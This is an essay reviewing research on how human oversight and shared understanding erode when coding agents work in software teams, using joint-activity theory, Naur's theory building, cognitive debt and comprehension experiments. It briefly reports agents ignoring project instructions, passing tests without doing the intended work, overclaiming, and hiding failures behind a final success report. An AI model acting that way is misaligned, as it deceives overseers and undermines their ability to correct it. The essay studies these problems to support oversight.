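# How human oversight erodes when AI works as a member of an engineering team

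## What a team needs in order to oversee an AI agent

Human oversight of an AI agent is the ability of the people on its team to notice, understand and correct errors in its work. An agent is an AI system that plans multi-step work and carries it out with tools, searching and editing files, running commands and checking the results. Software teams were early users. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt, 2026) defines a coding agent as a large language model combined with a generic coding "harness", the program that connects the model to files and commands. Examples are Claude Code, OpenAI Codex and GitHub Copilot CLI. The paper dates such tools' arrival in the mainstream to February 2025, when Claude Code appeared.

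Software teams developed their checks for human colleagues. One programmer wrote the code, another read it, and either could explain what it was for. Agents now do much of the writing and testing and some of the reading, but people are still responsible for the result. When Ververs and colleagues surveyed 242 developers in August and September 2026, almost all agreed that developers must answer for an agent's mistakes. They recruited respondents through their own networks and LinkedIn, and nearly two thirds of those who named a country worked in Germany, so the sample does not represent any defined population. But a person can be responsible for a mistake without having had a real chance of catching it. That chance depends on conditions that teamwork researchers described about twenty years before coding agents existed.

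### One change, from instruction to release

Suppose an online shop wants to delete the accounts of inactive customers, and a developer gives the job to a coding agent. She types an instruction of two or three sentences, perhaps adding which files matter, which conventions the shop follows and what the agent must leave alone. A single word can lead to an error. The shop considers a customer who pays for a yearly subscription active even if he never logs in, but the instruction contains only the word "inactive". The developer could prevent this by stating the purpose of the job, its limits and what would count as success. Ververs and colleagues examined the 2025 writings of four well-known programmers who were early users of agents, and found that all four settled these things before they delegated anything.

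The agent then searches the codebase, which is all of the program's source files, and produces a plan. Reading the plan is the easiest time to catch the misreading, since no file has changed yet. A line such as "select accounts with no login for 24 months" would reveal the mistake to anyone who knows about the subscribers. Planning is also less exclusively human work than it was. Ververs and colleagues asked their 2026 respondents who should do each of 19 tasks, and for most of these they could predict the answer from the four programmers' practice. Two of the predictions failed outright among users of coding agents, because tasks that had belonged to the human alone had become shared. Ververs and colleagues attribute one change to agents' improved planning and the other to better automatic handling of context.

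The agent then changes files and runs commands on a branch, a separate line of the code that leaves the main version untouched. Depending on the settings, it stops before certain steps to request an action approval, which is a person's permission to do something such as run a command or read a file. Many developers also confine the agent to a sandbox, a closed-off environment that limits the damage a wrong command can do. During this stage a person can watch the edits, interrupt the agent, redirect it or refuse an approval.

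A test is a small program that runs part of the code and compares the result with an expected one. Agents run tests themselves, along with linters (programs that scan code for suspicious patterns) and type checkers (programs that scan it for mismatched kinds of data), and then fix whatever fails. This removes many mistakes, but it won't catch the one about the subscribers if the agent also wrote the tests from the same reading of "inactive". The tests will then pass even though both they and the code are wrong. To notice the error, a person has to check what the tests expect as well as whether they pass.

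The agent now submits a pull request, which is a set of proposed changes to the main code. In code review, someone other than the author reads the pull request and approves it, asks for changes or rejects it. The reviewer sees the lines added and removed, usually with a summary and the test results. The four programmers let agents assist with review but kept the decision to accept or discard, and they read more closely where the risk was higher. Unless somebody attaches the developer's exchange with the agent, though, the reviewer is at a disadvantage because she can't see the instructions that produced the code.

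The merge adds the pull request to the main code. A team can still undo it fairly easily by merging another change that removes the lines. The release then puts the merged code into the running system. An error that gets this far has escaped every check, and people learn of it from monitoring software or angry customers. They can restore the previous version of the program, but they can recover any accounts the error deleted only if someone kept a copy.

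A person could step in at half a dozen places. To do so at any of them, she needs to know what the shop meant by "inactive", have some idea of what the agent will do, see what it did, and be able to redirect it.

### The theory of joint activity

The fullest account of these conditions comes from research on human teams. *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity* (Klein, Feltovich and colleagues, 2004) extends the psychologist Herbert Clark's analysis of conversation to coordination in general, using relay races, highway traffic and high-school football coaching as test cases. It defines an activity as joint when the parties intend to work together and their work is interdependent, meaning that what one does depends in some significant way on what the other does. Two researchers who each write half a paper and join the halves at the end are working in parallel, so their work is not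 interdependent in this sense.

Work with a coding agent meets the test of interdependence when the developer corrects the plan, answers the agent's questions and changes her own next step in response to its findings. If she only sends an instruction and merges whatever comes back, the work is not interdependent, and she misses most of the opportunities described above.

People who enter a joint activity also enter what Klein and colleagues call the Basic Compact, a usually tacit agreement to do the work that coordination takes. They illustrate it with two people driving home from a party in separate cars. Bob does not know the way, so he follows Alice, who does. While he follows, she can't run a red light or dodge through heavy traffic, and she may have to give up a quicker route because it is harder to follow. If she decides to drop out, she has to let Bob know first. The compact commits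 each party to set aside some of its own short-term goals, stay reasonably predictable, acknowledge signals, and look out for misunderstandings and repair them. The parties have to renew it continually. It is also hard to arrange through a go-between. If a friend tells Alice that Bob will be following, Bob still can't be sure that she agreed.

With the compact in place, coordination has three requirements: mutual predictability, common ground and directability. Mutual predictability means that each party can anticipate the other's actions well enough to coordinate, including how long a job will take and how hard it will be. Shared routines help, partly because they make silence informative. If a colleague always sends a message before touching the payment code, silence suggests that they haven't touched it. People also predict each other by imagining what they would do in the other's place,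 but Klein and colleagues warned that this shortcut usually fails with machines. Directability means that one party can change what another is doing as conditions and priorities change.

Common ground is the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that the parties share and keep repairing as they work. It includes what they knew before they started, what has happened since, and the present state of the job; among its most useful contents are each party's role, skills, goals and current workload. Clark (1996), in *Common ground*, a chapter of his book *Using Language*, gives an exact condition. A proposition *p* is common ground in a group if there is some basis *b* such that:

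1. every member has information that *b* holds;
2. *b* indicates to every member that every member has that information;
3. *b* indicates *p* to the members.

Clark's example is a father and son looking at a conch shell on a beach. The scene is the basis for their common ground because it shows them both a shell and each can tell that the other is taking it in. Clark prefers this formulation to the better-known endless series (I know that you know that I know, and so on) because no mind could hold the series. His formulation also shows how two people can agree and still lack common ground. Suppose the father and son each believe that they both expect the father home at six. The father believes this because he left a note, which the son never read. The son believes it because he left a different note, which the father never got. Their beliefs match but have different bases, and neither is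 justified.

The reviewer is at a disadvantage for the same reason. The developer's understanding of "inactive" may come from a lunch conversation with the sales department that the reviewer missed. She shares with the developer what Clark calls communal common ground, the things that members of a profession can expect of each other, such as knowing the programming language and its customs. She lacks personal common ground, which comes from direct experience together. How much this matters depends on the job. *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) adopts Clark's term "grounding" for establishing that both sides have understood, and his observation that people move on once they have met a "grounding criterion". Klein and colleagues add that the criterion varies with what is at stake, so a nod is enough in small talk, while two people drafting a contract want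 more evidence. Deleting customer accounts likewise calls for more evidence than renaming a variable.

*How to make automated systems team players* (Christoffersen and Woods, 2002) adds observability to these requirements. People need to be able to see what an automated agent is doing, and what it will do next, relative to the state of the process. The paper treats observability and directability as the two characteristics that designers must build in from the beginning. It also claims that many systems that seem to work well perform adequately only because the people in them make up for machines that communicate poorly.

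A flight simulator study by Sarter and Woods, which Klein and colleagues recount, shows what can go wrong when people can't easily see what an automated system is doing. Pilots programmed a landing approach with several altitude limits into the flight computer. Air traffic control then changed the runway. When the pilot entered the new runway, the computer accepted it and dropped the altitude limits, which still applied. The only sign was that two indications disappeared from the display. Of 18 experienced pilots, 4 never noticed or understood what had happened, and only 2 of the other 14 recovered before the aircraft broke the limits. The study was small and covered one quirk in one generation of cockpit equipment, but a similar problem arises in software work. A developer who gives an agent a constraint early in a long session and changes the goal later also needs to know whether the constraint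 still holds.

### Turning the theory into design requirements

Bradshaw and Feltovich, who helped develop the theory, later helped turn it into a method for engineers. *Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) applies the method to robots and starts from interdependence. It distinguishes hard dependencies, which must be met for the work to go ahead, from soft ones, which offer a chance to do it better. A robot that can lift no more than 50 pounds has a hard dependency on help with anything heavier. If a robot recognises coffee mugs most of the time, the dependency is soft, because a person can make it more reliable. For each part of a task, the designer lists who could perform it, how dependably, and who could support the performer, then works out how much observability, predictability and directability that support would require. The aim is to provide enough of each without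 overdoing it, since surplus information can get in the way.

When an agent could write only fragments of a program, people had to assemble and repair its output, and so they understood it. By the definitions of Johnson and colleagues, this was a hard dependency, because the work could not be completed without people. An agent that can write, test and merge a whole change depends on people only for reliability. Human checking is then a soft dependency, which a team in a hurry can drop without stopping the work.

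An older alternative to coactive design grades automation by level, according to how much of a function the machine performs. National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) describes the dispute over these scales. Critics, including Bradshaw and Woods, object that the scales fix the division of labour in advance and treat people and machines as interchangeable. Kaber and Endsley reply that levels can change from moment to moment, and that the scales have made it possible to measure how automation affects people's awareness and workload. These measurements are valuable, partly because they bear on what Lisanne Bainbridge in 1983 called the ironies of automation, the tendency of advanced automation to make human skill more crucial while giving people less practice. The joint activity approach is more useful for following a single error through a team, because it directs attention to what passes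 between team members. Researchers on coding agents have begun to draw on it too. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) cites the same three requirements, but cautions that they identify what to consider without explaining how to combine the evidence from prompts, visible activity and people's explanations.

### How understanding fails without anyone noticing

Clark describes communication as a ladder with four rungs. The receiver of a message must attend to it, perceive its contents, understand it and act on it. Inferring a lower rung from a higher one is usually safe, because someone who has acted on a message has probably read it. Inferring a higher rung from a lower one is risky, and Klein and colleagues trace a class of failures to it. For example, a message may be sent but never read, or read but not understood.

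People routinely make the upward inference about agents. A developer sees in the log that the agent opened the file of company conventions and assumes that the conventions shaped the code. People also do this with each other, as when a team assumes that a reviewer who opened a pull request knows what is in it. Even the downward inference, from action to understanding, is weaker with agents. When a colleague acts sensibly on an instruction, that is decent evidence that she understood it. An agent can misread the main word of the same instruction and still produce tidy, working code that makes it appear to have understood.

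The most instructive failure Klein and colleagues describe is one of their own, which they call the Fundamental Common Ground Breakdown. Gary had given a talk in Scotland, and the organisers of a meeting in Vienna wanted the same one. He could not go, so his colleague Dave agreed to stand in, on the understanding that he would only have to repeat Gary's presentation. Gary asked Veronica, his production associate, to send it to Dave, and she did. The day before the flight, Gary found Dave under pressure, still pulling materials together. Veronica had taken "the presentation" to mean the slides, but Gary meant everything he had used in Scotland, including handouts for an exercise, which were in a separate text file.

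The breakdown has four steps:

1. Party A believes that party B has some piece of knowledge.
2. B does not have it, and does not know that he is supposed to.
3. So B does not ask for it.
4. A takes the absence of a question as confirmation that B has it.

This is worse than ignorance, because A interprets everything B does according to the mistaken belief and explains away the first oddities. The discrepancy grows until something happens that makes no sense. Gary was lucky to stop by. In another case from the paper, an airline dispatcher rerouted a flight around thunderstorms, briefed the captain and turned to the thirty or so other aircraft he was responsible for. The next air traffic control centre put the flight back on its original route. The captain agreed, assuming that the controllers there knew about the weather. They didn't, and the aircraft flew through the storm front, short of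 fuel.

The same four steps occur, with hardly any change, when a coding agent takes Dave's place. The developer assumes that the agent understands "inactive" as the shop does. It does not, and nothing in its instructions reveals the difference. The agent asks no questions, and she takes the smooth progress as a good sign. Klein and colleagues doubt that having the receiver repeat the message back would help, since Veronica would have mentioned the text file only if she had already been unsure about it. Gary would have done better to explain his purpose, which was for Dave to run the same session in Vienna. In the shop's case, "we want to stop storing data about people who have left us" would have helped the agent more than any definition of inactivity. A team that loses track of such purposes across many changes builds up what engineers call cognitive debt.

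### What coordination costs, and what agents would have to do

All of this takes time, and Klein and colleagues name four kinds of overhead. Synchronization overhead is the time one party spends waiting for another to finish, and communication overhead is the effort of managing a handoff. Redirection overhead is the work wasted between a change of direction and the moment everyone has heard of it. Diagnosis overhead is the extra effort of finding a problem's cause when several parties contributed to it. These overheads limit how finely it makes sense to divide a job. A 400-metre relay with 24 runners, for example, would lose too much time to handoffs. But a team that cuts back on signals to reduce overhead makes a breakdown more likely. An agent may write a change in minutes, but a reviewer still needs just as long to find out what the change was for.

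Johnson and colleagues relate their requirements to ten challenges for making automation a "team player", which largely the same circle of researchers had published in 2004. Those on predictability and directability restate requirements already described. Five others add something for coding agents:

- Revealing status and intentions. An agent should make visible what it is trying to do and when it is in difficulty. In the cockpit, automation could compensate for ice building up on a wing without any outward sign until it reached the limit of its powers, and the crew then took over late and unprepared. An agent that works its way around one failing command after another and reports only the final success leaves a developer in much the same position.
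- Interpreting signals. The ideal agent, for Klein and colleagues, would grasp what a pause or a quickening pace on the human side means. A developer who stops commenting on an agent's work may be satisfied with it, or may have stopped reading.
- Goal negotiation. If the job of deleting accounts collides with a duty to keep invoices, the agent has to bring the conflict to a person before it settles the matter in code.
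- Attention management. Silence leaves people to discover changes for themselves, while a flood of minor messages buries the one that matters. Fixed alarm thresholds tend to go off too early or too late.
- Controlling the costs of coordination. Klein and colleagues wanted agents to conform to people's needs, so that people would not have to adapt to the agents.

There has been less progress on the last point than one might expect. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) says that agents should infer unstated goals, state their assumptions and signal uncertainty, but observes that today it is mostly users who adapt, by learning to phrase requests in ways that agents can handle. Two of the challenges also conflict, because the more an agent adapts to its user, the harder it becomes for the user to predict.

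### Is the agent a teammate?

This approach depends on the idea of a "compact", a word that many researchers reject. A compact is a commitment, and it is doubtful that an AI system can make one. Klein and colleagues conceded that no automation then existing or in prospect could enter fully into the kind of compact that people make. The best they could imagine was a partner like a young child, literal-minded and poor at anticipating. Part of their evidence is now out of date. They cited navigation services that could find the shortest route but not the least confusing one, a request that a language model can handle. Their doubt about commitment holds up better. They report an objection from William Clancey, who argued that real collaboration requires a kind of consciousness that lets a party have a project of its own, beyond an assigned task. He preferred the word "assistant".

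People can feel that an AI agent shares a commitment with them when it may not. According to *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026), joint commitment requires each partner to support the other's role and set aside personal goals that get in the way, but people need only see a machine as minimally goal-directed to feel that commitment with it. An agent that writes "I'll make sure the subscribers are safe" easily meets that condition. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026), which deals with military systems, questions whether an AI could be sincere at all and suggests that trust may suffer once people regard its signs of sincerity as programming.

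Critics object to calling AI a collaborator for several reasons. Evans, Robbins and Bryson (2023) argue in *Do We Collaborate With What We Design?* that collaboration requires parties of similar status, and that respect for human dignity may require a sharp distinction between real and false peers. Sarkar (2023) argues that the word "collaboration" hides the human labour behind AI systems, and proposes "tool" or "instrument" instead. Ben Shneiderman prefers "supertool". *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) traces that preference to Douglas Engelbart's work in the 1960s on extending human intellect, which it contrasts with J. C. R. Licklider's vision of a partnership between people and computers. It insists that the choice affects how engineers build systems as well as how they talk about them, since engineers who build a tool keep the user in control.

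Defenders of the word "teammate" answer that it implies less than critics suppose. *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making* denies that it implies human-like agency, and values the term because it forces people to clarify who has authority and who is responsible. Klein and colleagues kept the language of teamwork because it might guide designers towards automation that surprises people less. But the defenders disagree among themselves. *Human–Autonomy Teaming* counts agency, the capability and authority to act, as a necessary characteristic of a teammate. *Defining human-AI teaming the human-centered way* quotes a definition by O'Neill and co-workers in which a team depends on whether people recognise the machine as a member. *What's in a Name?* (2026) finds that adoption of the term has outpaced the evidence about it.

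*AI, Trust, and Teaming* takes a position between the two camps. It calls the people in charge "handlers", who carry responsibility for the system and so should have a say in its retraining when it makes mistakes. It also warns that treating an opaque and possibly unpredictable system like a hammer is risky, if not negligent. That seems right for coding agents, because a team doesn't need to predict what a hammer will do, but it does need to predict, observe and redirect an agent that edits files for an hour on its own. Agents can meet these requirements to varying degrees, and a team can check how well its agent does so without settling whether it makes promises.

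If the people on a team are the only ones who can keep the Basic Compact, they have to watch for lost common ground and repair it for both sides. The developers interviewed for *From Correctness to Collaboration* (2025) seem to have sensed this. They complained that both junior colleagues and agents rush into tasks without thinking about the consequences, but they expected the juniors to grow out of it and saw it as a built-in limitation of the agents. A junior developer who had once misread "inactive" would probably ask next time, but with an agent, someone has to write the shop's definition where the agent will use it and then check that the agent used it.

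## How shared understanding of the code is lost

A developer who writes an account-deletion job by hand has to settle questions that her instruction to an agent would have left open, such as what happens to a deleted customer's invoices and what to do if the job fails halfway through. By the time the job works, she can explain why it looks the way it does, even though she didn't set out to learn that. In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), Peter Naur considered this knowledge the main product of programming, and the program text and documentation secondary.

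### Programming as theory building

Naur borrowed his notion of a theory from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. A person has a theory of an activity if she can do it well and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. A programmer who has the theory of a program knows what each part of the code deals with in the world and why it is written the way it is. When somebody asks for a change, she can see how the request resembles what the program already does, and so where the change belongs. Naur argued that this knowledge can't all be written down, because recognising that two situations are alike, like recognising a face, can't be reduced to rules.

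His best evidence is a story about a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. One group wrote it, and a second group wanted to extend it to a slightly larger programming language. The second group had the full program text, long written discussions of the design, and the first group's personal advice, but several of its major proposals ignored facilities that the documentation discussed at length, and would have added patches that ruined the design's simplicity. The first group saw the problem at once and suggested simple solutions within the existing structure. Other programmers later took over the extended compiler without that advice. About ten years later, the original structure was still visible, but haphazard additions had made it ineffective.

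Naur drew his cases from his own experience or from other people's firsthand accounts, and he took no measurements. But his account explains how a program can decay even when every change to it works. Programmers can usually make a given change in many ways that produce the right behaviour, but only someone with the theory of the program can tell which of them fit the design.

### Technical, cognitive and intent debt

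Technical debt is the extra work that messy code and hurried shortcuts create later. *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (Storey, 2026) builds on Naur to add two more kinds. Cognitive debt is the erosion of a team's shared understanding of its system, and intent debt is a lack of recorded goals, constraints and reasons. Some writers also use "comprehension debt" for the gap between how much code an individual developer can produce with AI and how much of it they understand.

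These debts make each other worse. When nobody has recorded a system's purpose, newcomers can't learn it, and developers who don't understand the system can't record its purpose for those who join later. Agents can reduce technical debt by tidying code and adding tests, so a team's code may get cleaner while the team understands it less.

Storey saw this in an entrepreneurship course she taught. One student team built its product quickly until week eight, when simple changes began to break things in unexpected places. The students blamed messy code. When Storey went through it with them, nobody could explain why the team had made certain design decisions or how the parts were supposed to work together. The case illustrates her idea, but it doesn't show that AI caused the trouble, because she had no comparison team working without AI.

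### How one reason goes missing

Suppose the shop's agent discovers that deleting an account from the database also deletes everything attached to it, including invoices the shop has to keep. The agent sensibly blanks the customer's name and address instead and leaves the empty account in place. The developer runs the job, sees that the old customers no longer appear and that the tests pass, and merges the change. She then closes her session with the agent, the only place where the reason for the empty accounts was recorded.

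Seven months later, a colleague finds thousands of nameless accounts. He assumes they are left over from abandoned sign-ups and has an agent delete them. The invoices disappear, but the tests for this clean-up pass too, because they only cover sign-ups.

Klein and colleagues' Fundamental Common Ground Breakdown fits this case step by step, but now it occurs between two people:

1. The colleague believes that the developer knows how her own change works.
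2. She doesn't know about the empty accounts, and doesn't know that there is anything to know.
3. So she never asks the agent about them or mentions them to the team.
4. The colleague takes her silence as a sign that the accounts don't matter.

His belief would have been reasonable a few years ago. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues, 2026) reviews accounts from practitioners, one of whom wrote, "Normally you trust that the author understands their own code," and added that this was no longer safe with AI. The shop's case is also harder to repair than the one about the slides, because Gary knew what he had meant by "the presentation" and could have told Dave. At the shop, no person ever knew the reason, so the colleague could have asked everyone on the team without finding out.

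### Do people understand code better when they have written it?

*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) reports the most direct test, a crossover experiment in which every participant worked under every condition. The 35 participants were students, academic staff and professional developers. Each solved one small Java problem by hand and another with a chat model, and only read the description of a third. The problems were to remove the last line break from a text, convert percentages to grades, and calculate invoices for different types of customer. The researchers varied which problem went with which condition, tested every solution, and sent back any that failed.

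Participants thought the experiment was about code quality and efficiency, so they had no special reason to study their code. The experimenter then planted four errors in each program the participant had produced and five in a ready-made solution to the third problem. Examples included reversing a condition or swapping a plus for a minus. Participants had to find the errors by reading, without any tools.

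Participants found 88.5% of the errors in code they had written themselves, taking 2 minutes 3 seconds on average. In code they had produced with the model, they found 80% in 2 minutes 33 seconds, and in unseen code they found 66.9% in over four minutes. After adjusting for skill, task and order, the researchers estimated 32.5 seconds per error for self-written code, 41.6 for generated code and 87.2 for unseen code. The difference between self-written and generated code only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.043). The much larger gap between generated and unseen code suggests that prompting a model and judging its answers also builds some understanding.

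Memory explains part of the difference. Participants said they recognised 59% of the errors they found in self-written code by remembering the original, compared with 34% in generated code. Five also thought that making mistakes while writing had taught them where to look, and developers can't learn this way when a model writes correct code the first time.

How people used the model also mattered. In an unplanned analysis, Oertel and colleagues measured how much of each final program came from the model's answers, and how much of the problem description the participant had copied into the prompts. High values on both measures were associated with much slower error-finding. Participants also didn't spend the time they saved on extra checking, since they ran tests about as often in both conditions. Ten admitted that they had checked the generated code only superficially, including one who stopped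 once the tests passed and called the rest "a problem for my future self".

Writing by hand took about 25 minutes and working with the model under 15, so participants saved ten minutes and lost only half a minute when checking. But each problem involved only one method, a single named block of code. Three participants who saw little or no difference in understanding on these small problems expected a bigger difference on larger tasks. The participants also used a chat model, so they had to put the code in place and test it themselves. An agent would have done both, leaving them less contact with the code. The difference could also shrink with a stronger model, which, as Oertel and colleagues point out, might write code closer to what developers expect.

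Another reason for caution is that the experimenter planted the errors after the participants had finished, so anyone who remembered the correct version had an advantage. An agent's mistake is there from the first reading, so the reader has no correct version to remember.

### An agent, and two experiments that found little

Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) tested a coding agent in *(Im)Paired Programming*. They gave 54 computer science students up to 50 minutes to build a browser game, a variant of tic-tac-toe. Half had an agent that edited their files. The other half had a chatbot that couldn't see their code and gave only general snippets of up to five lines, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. Afterwards the students answered twelve questions about their own programs, seeing only the snippets that the researchers showed them. These questions didn't measure lasting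 skill, which Shen and Tamkin had studied in developers learning a new software library.

The agent's users finished the game faster and more accurately but scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on the questions about its code, a large effect by convention. They did worse on three of the four kinds of question, such as which functions the program contained and what a snippet was for, but not on predicting how the game would behave if a snippet changed. Oversight arguably depends most on that kind of understanding, so the result is less damning than the overall gap alone would be.

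The students then had to extend their games without the agent. Those who had used it started from better programs but did only slightly better than those who had used the chatbot. When the researchers adjusted for the quality of the first program, the chatbot users did better. Among the agent users, students who accepted edits file by file averaged 0.78 out of 1 on the comprehension questions, compared with 0.62 for those who accepted edits by typing the next request. The students who accepted edits file by file also knew more to begin with, and they still averaged less than the chatbot group.

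Two other experiments found no clear loss. In *Faster but Not Wiser*, Qiao, Shihab and colleagues (2025) asked 15 graduate students to add features to an unfamiliar web application of 3,818 lines, first without GitHub Copilot and then with it. With Copilot, they passed an average of 7.2 of 13 tests, up from 4.2, and took half as long on the first part of the task. They scored 52% on comprehension without Copilot and 48% with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But everyone used Copilot second, and already knowing the application should have raised their second score. One student passed nine tests but scored zero on the questions about what would happen if existing code were removed. After writing code, students who understood more went back to inspect it 4.7 times as often as the others, though they may simply have been better programmers.

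In *Grasping AI Reliance in Program Comprehension and Coding*, Alakmeh, Anderson and colleagues (2026) had 21 students add user registration to an online shop with a codebase of about 250 files. Eleven could use ChatGPT and ten had only ordinary web resources. Comprehension scores were almost the same, at 0.59 with AI and 0.62 without, again on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers then grouped participants by how they relied on AI. Eight "AI-steered" developers, who depended on it to understand or plan the work, averaged 0.36, about half the score of everyone else. None of them completed a task without AI.

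That contrast is weaker than it looks. Alakmeh and colleagues used the comprehension results to sort people into groups, so low scores partly defined the low-scoring group. Three of the eight had no access to AI during the experiment, so the tool can't have caused their results. The grouping is probably better evidence of who relies on AI than of how AI affects them.

Two experiments found a loss and two did not, and one likely reason is that they tested people on different code. Oertel and colleagues and Balepur and colleagues each asked about programs that people had just produced. Qiao and colleagues asked about an existing application, and Alakmeh and colleagues graded sketches of how an existing application fitted together, along with answers about details of the change. Writing a feature teaches people about that feature, but there is less reason to expect it to teach them about the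 rest of the system. The tools also left people with different amounts of work. People using ChatGPT had to find the right places for its code in at least five files, whereas the agent in Balepur and colleagues' experiment made the edits itself.

The third reason is sample size. With ten or eleven people per group and widely varying scores, the true difference in Alakmeh and colleagues' experiment could be up to about a fifth of the scale in either direction, so its null result can't rule out a loss as large as many people fear. Balepur and colleagues' experiment comes closest to how teams work now, but it tested students building one small game with a model that is no longer current. All four experiments tested individuals in a single session, so they can't show whether a team's debt grows over months.

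### Why the debt stays unnoticed while tests pass

Most of the evidence so far on how teams lose shared understanding of their code comes from practitioners' accounts of their own work. Tavantzis and colleagues reviewed 76 sources from February 2025 to September 2026, mostly articles by individual practitioners, with some from companies and a few research preprints. They define cognitive debt as the gap between what a team understands and what it needs to understand for its present or future work. By this definition, a team can't determine its debt by examining the software alone, because the debt depends on work the team may not have started.

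The accounts give several reasons why teams overlook the loss of understanding. Tests check how a program behaves, not whether anyone can explain it. Agents write tidy code, which readers easily mistake for code that somebody has thought through. When changes start to go wrong, engineers tend to blame technical debt, as Storey's students did, but tidying the code won't restore the missing understanding. Storey also cites research by Shaw and Nave that people who adopt AI output with minimal scrutiny become more confident even when the AI is wrong. A team may therefore feel that it understands its system better than it does. The effects appear when the team has to change the system or deal with an outage. One writer contrasted a ten-minute fix by someone who understands the system with a four-hour investigation when nobody does.

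These accounts are good evidence of what worries practitioners, but they can't reliably show how common it is. People who blog about AI may be unusually keen on it or unusually sceptical, and Tavantzis and colleagues deliberately report no frequencies. The accounts are also not independent of each other. Their number peaked in March 2026, the month after a blog post by Storey, a co-author of the review, popularised the term. The reviewers did exclude posts that merely restated hers.

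*Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (Latif, Raihan and colleagues, 2026) reports similar evidence from a survey of 116 professional developers in Bangladesh, 93% of whom agreed that an AI had solved a problem for them which they could not explain afterwards. The figure doesn't show how often this happens, and a single occasion in a long career would be harmless. The paper also reports that developers understood code that they had written themselves or that followed their team's shared conventions, and that seniority made little difference. Conventions solve at least part of Naur's problem, because a team that has agreed how it handles deletions already has some of the theory of any code that follows the agreement.

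Companies seem to be taking this loss of understanding seriously. In *Skills for the future software profession*, Roychoudhury, Kang and Ray (2026) report on two round-tables of researchers and practitioners in Singapore and New York. They warn that software can keep working while the organisation forgets the assumptions and business rules behind it. Industry participants said they were putting more effort into maintaining specifications, prompts and records of agents' work alongside the code.

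### Did anyone ever understand the whole system?

Some practitioners in the review think the alarm is exaggerated. They argue that no one person ever understood a large system, and that developers have always used libraries they didn't understand and pasted in answers from the internet, so AI only amplifies an old bad habit.

Storey grants nearly all of this. In her view, a team's members need to understand enough between them to change the system safely, and to know who knows what. She thinks AI has changed how fast gaps in that understanding grow and how hard they are to detect. That is plausible, but nobody has yet measured it by following teams over time. At the shop, it would be fine for most people to know nothing about the empty accounts if someone else did, but nobody does. When people wrote the code, usually at least one person had once known how it worked, although she might have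 forgotten or left.

A better objection is that a team can now ask an agent about the code. Naur's second group failed with documentation but succeeded with advice from people who could respond to its proposals. An agent that has read all of the code can also respond to proposals, at any hour, and today's models are much better at doing so than the ones in these experiments. This may well be enough for questions about what the code does, because the answers are in the code.

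Asking an agent to explain the code works less well for the reasons behind it. Nothing in the shop's code shows that the empty accounts protect the invoices, unless the first agent left a comment. A later agent might work this out from the database structure, or it might give a plausible but wrong reason. One writer in the review considered a confident invention worse than an admission of ignorance. Storey worries that generated explanations make a team appear to understand the code, and so make the debt harder to detect.

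The experiments provide only weak evidence about whether such explanations help people. In Balepur and colleagues' study, the six students who asked the agent to explain the project scored no better than those who pasted in the task description. Ten of Qiao and colleagues' 15 participants said that Copilot had not helped them understand the application, and those who understood least spent 24% of their time reading its answers, compared with 8% for the others. These groups are small, and people who are confused have more reason to ask for help.

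Even good explanations only help people who ask for them. The developer at the shop didn't know there was anything to ask about, and her colleague thought he already knew. An explanation can also rest on the same mistake as the code, and so fail to reveal it. If an agent has taken "inactive" to mean "has not logged in", it may well say that its code deletes inactive customers, and everyone at the shop will agree this is what they wanted.

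## How developers predict whether an agent's work is right

A developer who asks an agent to explain its code still has to decide whether to believe the explanation. Checking everything would use up the time the agent saved, so she checks where she expects trouble. Her chance of catching an error therefore depends on how well she can predict what the agent will do with an instruction, which parts of the job it will get wrong, and whether it will ask when something is unclear. At the online shop, a developer who expected the agent to ask about any ambiguous word would have seen little reason to study its plan for deleting "inactive" customers.

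### Surprises in the cockpit and in code

Aviation researchers met this problem when airliners became highly automated. *Automation surprises* (Sarter, Woods and Billings, 1997) describes events in which an automated system does something its operators did not expect or fails to do something they expected. The simulator study in which a change of runway wiped out the altitude limits is an example. The computer followed its programming, but the pilots were wrong about what it would do.

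A pilot who has been surprised by the computer once can learn to expect that behavior, because the computer will do the same thing next time. Coding agents are less consistent. Many projects keep instructions in a file that the agent loads at the start of each session. Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, used automatically generated scripts to check whether agents' changes complied with such instructions. Of the 2,053 instructions they could check, agents followed 54.4% every time and never followed 37.3%.

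The study is better evidence that agents disregard many instructions than a guide to which ones. Half of the instructions had come up three times or fewer, and a quarter only once, so many of the all-or-nothing results may be due to chance. In a spot check, about three in ten of the scripts also failed to measure the instruction properly. If the split does prove to be that sharp, it would help a supervisor, who would only have to learn which instructions her agent ignores.

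A developer's knowledge of an agent can also go out of date. In METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), maintainers, who decide what enters a project's main code, reviewed pull requests by successive models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed far more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more changes that passed the tests without doing what they were meant to do. With Claude 4 Opus, the next model, many failures shifted from failed tests to poor code quality. A reviewer who had learned where one model went wrong would have looked for the wrong problems in the next one's work, although METR did not study reviewers' expectations.

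The program around the model can change too. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) cites a user's bug report from July 2026 about Claude Code. The user reported that a new version included an instruction for one model not to hand work to subagents (further agents that take on part of a job) unless asked, and that this overrode users' own settings without notice.

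### How experienced developers supervise agents

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how developers cope with this. In July and August 2025, the three Microsoft researchers held interviews of about an hour each with 17 developers who used agents for professional work at least once a week. Twelve used them daily, and 13 had programmed for seven years or more. Twelve worked at Microsoft, partly because developers elsewhere hesitated to discuss confidential work.

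The participants described four forms of oversight:

- A priori control means setting limits before the agent starts, through its settings and standing instructions. One developer kept a list of things the agent must never delete, while another simply used the defaults.
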